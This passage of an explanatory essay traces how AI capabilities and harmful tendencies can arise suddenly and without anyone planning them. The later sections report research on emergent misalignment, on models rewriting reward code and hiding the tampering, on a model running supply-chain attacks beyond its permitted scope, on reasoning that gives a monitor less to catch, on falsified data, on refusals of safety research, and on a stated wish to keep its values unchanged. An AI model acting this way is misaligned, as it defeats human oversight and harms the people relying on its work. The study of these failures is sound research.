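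The size of a jump also depends on the measure and trend chosen. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along an accelerating curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Its owners never filled its holds, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The telegraph cable of 1858 carried 98 words in 16 hours, which made it much faster than a ship for short messages but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

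Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting the less certain ones, while trends in all other measures had 0.7. By analogy, a narrow AI skill should be more likely to jump than a broad average of many skills.

### How steady progress produces a jump

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could set the record until one could fly more than 1,600 miles without landing, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the record all at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown that far, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

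Intercontinental missiles are a purer example. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to cross was certain to be much faster than aeroplanes. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

AI could cross a similar threshold. An AI that does research but needs a person's help once a day can't run a laboratory alone, however fast it works the rest of the time. Once it no longer needs that help, it can suddenly run one at the full speed it has gained over the years.

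Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

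The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ten or more years ahead of its earlier rate of progress. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards deep learning, was only a few years ahead of trend, although the earlier trend covered just two years. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, but AlexNet shows that an invention can transform a field without a large jump in the field's main measure.

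In almost all of the ten large jumps, people were trying to achieve roughly what they achieved. The Paris Gun is a partial exception, since the German army wanted to shell a city 75 miles away and broke the altitude record only because the shells had to climb 25 miles to reach it. The study is therefore evidence about how suddenly technology can advance, but it has little bearing on whether dangerous power can arise without anyone planning it.

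### Evolution, the first reactor and Castle Bravo

Human evolution is the clearest example of power arising without a plan. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have walked on the Moon and now largely determine where chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in a mind can enormously change what it can do. The arrival of humans was sudden and destructive for many other large animals.

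Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution had not been optimising for culture or technology. Natural selection favoured apes that left more surviving young, and a slight talent for accumulating knowledge did little to help them do so. Such talents stayed undeveloped until they began to help survival, and then improved quickly. But AI developers test and pay for usefulness at every stage, so a mediocre version of an ability should normally appear before an excellent one.

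This reply is persuasive for abilities that developers measure, but weaker for those they neglect. If automated research lacks only a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and hardly any benchmarks test for it, that ability could stay undeveloped, as culture did among apes, and then improve abruptly once somebody found a way to train it.

The analogy with the rise of humans is a poor guide to how fast AI could advance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Much of the human advantage came from knowledge that built up over thousands of generations while brains hardly changed. A language model gets much of that knowledge from its training text, so AI need not repeat this slow accumulation. Evolution does prove that an unguided search can produce a dominant species, but it took billions of years and did so once.

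Yudkowsky has also compared self-improving AI to Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built beneath a sports stand in 1942. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which may split more nuclei. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, then after n generations the activity has changed by a factor of

kⁿ.

A thousand generations reduce the activity to about 0.004% of its starting level if k = 0.99, and multiply it by about 21,000 if k = 1.01. As the team added layers of uranium and graphite, k rose gradually, until a small final addition turned a reaction that died away into one that sustained itself. The returns to software research have a similar threshold in the growth models.

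The comparison fails in two ways. First, uranium does not get harder to split as the reaction proceeds, whereas AI researchers may find each improvement harder than the last. Second, Fermi knew what would happen. He had calculated roughly which layer would make the pile self-sustaining, and he stopped at k ≈ 1.0006, where the activity doubled about every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge after a delay of seconds or more. Had k gone past about 1.0065, the reaction would no longer have depended on those late neutrons and would have grown far too fast for anyone to control by hand. The team ran the pile for a few minutes at half a watt and shut it down. The safety of the experiment depended on a good theory and precise measurements, while estimates of the corresponding quantity for AI research range from well below the threshold to well above it.

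In the Castle Bravo test the theory was wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 and produce tritium, which fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the rest, would contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons split it as well:

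⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

This reaction produced extra tritium (³H) and a neutron. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which had been outside the US-declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September.

Castle Bravo shows that errors in complex systems can do more than break them. Its designers overlooked a reaction, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as they had planned. But the mistake increased the power of a device that was built to explode, and no comparable mistake has ever turned a power station into a hydrogen bomb. The closest parallel in AI is Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at breaking into software, which extended a coding ability that Anthropic had trained on purpose.

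### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, when accuracy rose sharply.

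Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under only two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far an answer was from the correct one, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

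The effect is easy to reproduce with a task of many independent steps in which one mistake fails the whole.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Somebody who saw only the 50-step results would think that the model learned nothing as its accuracy on each step rose from 80% to 90%, and then acquired the ability all at once. Tracking the individual steps would have let them anticipate the jump.

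This weakens the claim that the abilities were unpredictable, but their effects could still be sudden, because real tasks, like the harsher scoring rule, often give no credit for partial success. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a burglar who opens nine of ten locks still can't get in. Tracking the steps also works only for a task that somebody has thought to break down and measure. If nobody is looking for an ability, the first evidence of it may be a complete success.

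### A leap on one benchmark and a steady rise on many

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have recently risen very steeply. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments, much like video games, that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's tests.

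*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives a score of 99.9% instead. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point gap appeared on a single day with no change to the model's weights. An ability can therefore appear after training, when someone writes better software around the model.

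The average over many benchmarks rose much more evenly. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has climbed in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Astra's score was slightly above the 165 expected for early September from Epoch AI's trend for earlier models, and well within the 90% range of 162 to 171.

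A leap on one test is compatible with a steady rise in general ability. To build a similar index for mathematics, Epoch AI assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is flat for models far below the difficulty, steep around it, and flat again above. Astra's ECI score is 12 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which set the 0.5% mark on ARC-AGI-3. If that benchmark behaved like one question with a = 0.48, those 12 points would raise the score from 0.5% to about 61%, very near the actual result. The same curve predicts only 11% for Opus 5, however, which in fact scored 30%. General ability could account for much of the leap, but progress on this kind of puzzle seems to have followed its own path as well.

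### Whether progress has already changed pace

The straight line since 2024 is steeper than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On three of the measures, two straight lines worked best, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This matches Grace's observation that jumps and changes of pace occur together.

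The jump was tiny by AI Impacts' measure. The two lines in Epoch AI's later data were less than five points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. But that measure is poorly suited to a field that moves this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than three times the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra. Even a two-year jump would be 28 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. A single release that improved that much could overwhelm the people responsible for safety, yet the jump would be too small for AI Impacts to record.

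It is also unclear what kind of growth this is. Epoch AI notes that several accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as the two lines, and that the three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training is easiest. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

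Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, took the opposite view in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He argued that progress up to late 2025 had no inflection point and that human spending drove all of it. His main graph can't establish the first claim, because he calculated its smooth line from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law instead of plotting measured results. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold, but gains have to shrink on any test where scores can't exceed 100%. His second claim, about human spending, is better supported for that period. The change of pace in 2024 coincided with training methods and extra computing power that people chose to introduce, and nothing in Epoch AI's analysis suggests that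 models had begun to improve themselves.

### Time horizons and the limits of the tests

Unlike an ordinary exam, METR's time horizon has no maximum score, because it is a length of time instead of a percentage. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

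Suppose that a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. Halving that chance then doubles its time horizon, so a steady fall in the error rate is enough to make the horizon grow exponentially. An increase from one hour to 16 means 16 times fewer errors. Success would rise from 50% to 96% on one-hour tasks, and from about one in 65,000 to one in two on 16-hour tasks. A company that used the model for short jobs would notice better reliability, but to a company that needed a two-day project done, the model would seem to gain the ability suddenly.

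This trend has also steepened. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, but its January revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that the rate will move back towards the old one in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer multiply it so cheaply. Commenters on the post added that progress at the 80% level already seemed to have slowed to its earlier rate. Under the simple model of constant errors, the 50% and 80% horizons would rise together, so either the recent 50% figures are noisy or models have improved more at completing long tasks occasionally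 than at completing them reliably.

METR's tests can no longer show which is true, because their tasks are too short for the best models. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. METR also measures some models late and skips others, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. A sudden jump in the horizon during 2026 could therefore have gone unrecorded.

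The tasks are also tidier than most work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its messiness scale of 0 to 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any tasks involved negotiating with someone or finding out what a client really wanted. A 16-hour horizon on such tasks doesn't mean a model can replace a person for two working days. It is better evidence about jobs that are themselves tidy and easy to check, such as finding flaws in software.

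## Experiments on harmful behaviour that nobody trained for

Accidental harm depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on the capabilities that benchmarks and time horizons measure. If harmful tendencies arose only when people built them on purpose, a model that learned one bad habit would acquire only that habit. Researchers test this by training a model on a narrow task and checking how it behaves in other situations.

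### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, already trained language models on code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

A control experiment showed that the flawed code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same code presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared. The two sets of training text were nearly identical except for the apparent intention behind the answers, which in the control was to help students by showing them a flaw rather than to slip it into a customer's software.

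A simplified calculation shows why intention could matter so much. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters that it learned from its training text, an honest assistant with a weight of 99.9% and a saboteur with a weight of 0.1%. When asked for code, the honest assistant would supply flawed code without a warning in 1% of cases and the saboteur in 50%. The saboteur is therefore 50 times as likely to produce each training example of such code. If training shifts the weights to match, the saboteur's weight rises to about 5% after one example and 71% after two. The saboteur also gives bad advice about medicine and money, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. If the examples instead show a teacher asking for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the weights stay the same.

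Real training is far slower than this. It could also favour a third character, such as a careless programmer who is harmless on every other subject, in which case the damage would stay narrow.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against Kruel's premise that the unintended effects of a design are merely chaotic. The researchers changed how the models wrote code, and the side effect was a recognisable kind of bad conduct in models that could still hold a conversation. Defenders of the engineering-difficulty argument can reply that the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, and that the models gained no new ability. They are right about ability, but the first reply is weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier research, that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the examples are benign. The same survey describes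 a beneficial side effect, in which a model fine-tuned on one set of facts may become more truthful about unrelated ones.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Several groups have looked inside the network for the source of the harmful behaviour. Their methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable things, such as sarcasm, and researchers can strengthen or suppress a pattern while the model runs.

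*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful training in four unrelated fields drew on one small set of patterns, which the model already had before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally produced misaligned behaviour at a rate of 27.7%, but the rate was 0.0% when the researchers removed these patterns from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Removing the patterns only from the updates to the model's weights left the rate at 26.6%. When the researchers added the patterns to a model that had never had the harmful training, the rate rose with the amount added, to as much as 45.4%. Because the researchers could both prevent the behaviour and produce it, the patterns are probably a cause of it.

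These patterns probably come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened patterns related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people use to get a model to break its rules, and weakened patterns related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate of misbehaviour back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

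Yet emergent misalignment did not reliably appear when they fine-tuned models on those human-written documents, though it did when they turned the same content into artificial pairs of requests and answers. One plausible reason is that a model learns how villains behave from a story about a villain, but learns how the assistant behaves from a villainous answer to a user. If so, dark fiction in the pretraining text is less dangerous than errors in post-training data. That data consists largely of such pairs, and companies increasingly generate it with other models.

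*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as shifting the assistant towards a darker character. To test this, the researchers asked models to play a variety of people and fill in questionnaires, and compared the answers before fine-tuning, after harmful fine-tuning and after harmless fine-tuning. Developers can reverse a shift in character, but they would have to rebuild the ability to keep characters apart if it were damaged. Vetter and colleagues succeeded in restoring normal behaviour, which suggests a shift, although a low rate of bad answers would not show whether the model could still tell its other characters apart.

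### From small cheats to larger ones

Companies accidentally reward AI models for cheating during training, even though none sets out to train a model that commits sabotage. A model that learns to cheat in this way, known as reward hacking, may also learn to ignore what people want more generally.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery of the user's political opinions and moving on to more serious misconduct, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had during training. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the tampering. A model without the earlier training never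 rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, tampering became rarer but did not stop.

A 0.14% rate of tampering is nearly negligible in a single conversation, but reinforcement learning can magnify it. Rare tampering is most likely to become common on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed. Suppose tampering always succeeds, honest attempts at a very hard problem succeed 1% of the time, and each round of training reproduces the two in proportion to their success. Tampering then grows from 0.14% of attempts to 12% after one round and 93% after two. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, tampering would still make up less than 1% of attempts after two rounds.

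The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. Denison and colleagues designed the tasks so that ways to cheat would be easy to find, and put the reward code where the model could access it. Developers can remove this opportunity by keeping the code out of the model's reach, but that does not remove the general habit of cheating.

### Consistent preferences in larger models

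A habit of cheating falls far short of a stable aim that a system pursues across tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether models acquire such aims as they get larger.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and fitted each outcome x with an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), so that the model chooses x over y with probability

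Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ(x) is one unit above μ(y) and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

If the formula predicts new choices well, the model's preferences fit a single scale of value. As models got larger, the fit improved steadily and circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, became rarer. The largest models gave circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples. Random answers would do so in a quarter of them, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

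Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable towards futures in which their values had changed. But larger models placed less value on power gained by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with size. Both results are evidence against models becoming more power-hungry as they get larger.

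Critics doubt that such answers reveal preferences at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the cultural preferences of leading models and found them highly unstable when the format of the question changed. A forced choice can also make a model appear to have an opinion when it has none, because it still has to pick an option. Averaging over the order of the options hides the instability. Suppose a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, which looks like a clear preference for x, even though the order of the options affected the answer more than their content.

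Instability of this kind cannot easily explain all of Mazeika and colleagues' result. They swap the order of the options, which cancels out any bias towards the first one. What remains should then look like indifference rather than a ranking of 500 outcomes with hardly any circular preferences. A better objection is that a consistent ranking need not be a goal. A model trained on a great deal of text about what people like could rank outcomes consistently without being disposed to bring any of them about. This would fit the finding that different models' rankings grew more alike with size, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training text. Choosing a letter also has no consequences for the model or anything else. Mazeika and colleagues say that their findings on changed values don't show that present models resist correction.

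### Consistent errors and random errors

Experiments on longer tasks have found less order. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by pursuing the wrong outcome consistently or by behaving erratically. They ran a model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how far single results scatter around that average.

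For example, suppose a company wants an agent to order 100 boxes of paper each week.

| Agent's orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The agent that always orders 120 behaves as if its goal differed from the company's, while the agent that alternates between 80 and 120 makes errors of the same size without pursuing any goal. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of the error "error-incoherence".

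The researchers measured how random the errors were in Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family, repeating most questions at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more erratic but about as accurate.

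As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks were quicker to learn the minimum's location than to learn to move towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

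This is a real difficulty for the picture of a relentless maximiser, but the random share of error can mislead because it doesn't measure how much error there is. If a better model cuts bias² from 400 to 4 and variance from 400 to 16, the random share rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model is more accurate and far steadier.

Small consistent errors may also matter more over long tasks than the measurements suggest. Suppose each step of a task adds a constant drift of 0.1 and an independent random error with variance 1. After n steps, the squared bias is 0.01n² and the variance is n. Random error therefore makes up 91% of the total squared error after ten steps but only 9% after a thousand, because random errors partly cancel while the drift accumulates. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share rose with task length, so their models did not behave like this. A model with a slight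 but consistent drift might, and thirty attempts at short tasks would be unlikely to reveal it.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had correct answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their results therefore make reward hacking more worrying relative to goals that arise for no visible reason.

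The findings of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged each model's answers over many repetitions. This removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Similarly, a person may rank careers the same way every year and still make erratic decisions on a stressful day. A model with consistent average preferences and erratic conduct could do serious damage, but it would be bad at carrying out a long plan to seize power unless it learned to notice and correct its own lapses. Averaging several attempts reduces the random variation, though an agent can't do this for an action it can take only once. With four attempts, the variance of the agent that orders 80 or 120 boxes would fall from 400 to 100.

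### Comparing successive models

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the claim by comparing the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of measures. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test and got a very different result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the institute's figures, shown in the last row of the table. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on.

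| Behaviour in testing | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Sought another way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard security problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct flagged in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
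| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the permitted scope of a simulated exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no such attacks. In its website summary, AISI describes the behaviour as more frequent in Astra than in previous OpenAI models. The exercises touched no real systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

OpenAI's better results are hard to dismiss, partly because it built the tests with the automated reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have practised on them. OpenAI designed the test with planted targets after the attack on Hugging Face, and says it built no training exercises specifically to match it. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The score of 0% suggests that this training carried over, and that good conduct, like bad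 conduct, can generalise to situations that nobody trained for.

The wording of the instructions probably explains part of the contrast. The institute gave Astra a difficult exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In early results that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra considered the permitted scope in its written reasoning every time but often went beyond it. OpenAI describes a similar tendency in coding, where the model sometimes assumes that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because no instruction ruled out OpenAI's planted targets either, and Astra left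 them alone.

Ability also affects the comparison, since a model must be willing and able to complete an attack. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 97% of its attempts and the other in 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs. A more capable model can therefore look worse without being more inclined to misbehave. The institute found that Astra also did more to prepare for attacks, such as deceiving simulated software developers, but this too requires skill.

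Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Astra completed the most attacks of the three models, but a developer who counted only requests for permission would call it the safest.

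Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such references in about half of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days for its evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may attack targets more freely because it thinks they are fake.

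The figures for simulated coding may also overstate Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with each model and had an automated monitor flag misconduct, largely by reading the model's written reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, so the monitor may have missed more of its misconduct. To illustrate with invented detection rates, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misconduct and only 45% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, and the improvement would almost vanish. Tests that score a model's actions directly, such as the office simulations, are less exposed to this problem. Even at the measured rate of 0.063%, Astra would receive about 630 serious flags in a million tasks.

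No single rate measures how well-behaved a model is. The same institute that recorded Astra's simulated attacks found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had likewise found no confirmed unprompted sabotage in four earlier models that worked as coding assistants in a simulated laboratory, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. The evidence fits a model that cuts corners to finish a difficult task better than it fits one with a standing aim to weaken human control. OpenAI similarly attributes most misconduct in the coding tasks to eagerness to finish and a generous reading of instructions.

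### Repairing known failures

If bad tendencies appear unintentionally, people can still be safe as long as they find and remove them quickly enough. AI may speed up this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes).

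Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions. The score was the percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 90% of cases closed 75% of the gap.

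Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean. A method that closed 75%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 33%, compared with 45% under an ordinary average, and a method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. This discouraged agents from improving one result at the expense of the others.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in most of the simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The improvements were often partial. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

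For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The study is better evidence that agents can easily produce many promising methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

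Developers will eventually need weaker models to correct stronger ones. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The score covered only the ten chosen problems.

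The automated researchers also cheated. A monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a step that the rules prohibited. None of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the safeguards have not been tested against agents that are.

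All ten problems already had a public test before the agents began. An agent that works by improving a score can't work on a problem that nobody has thought to measure, and nobody had thought to test for emergent misalignment or unrequested supply-chain attacks before they appeared unexpectedly. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training most likely to reward a model for getting around obstacles.

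The agents were fast because half an hour of training was enough to show whether an idea worked. Some dangerous failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and so rarely that researchers need many runs to observe one. If each test of a repair took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try 150 ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that repairs could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

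## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

If researchers need days to test a fix while capabilities improve on faster feedback, it matters how quickly companies now move from one model to the next and whether AI is speeding them up. Outsiders struggle to see this because a company may use a model in its own research for months before the public hears of it. Until late 2026, most of the evidence came from companies' counts of code and their employees' impressions.

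### Lines of code and staff estimates

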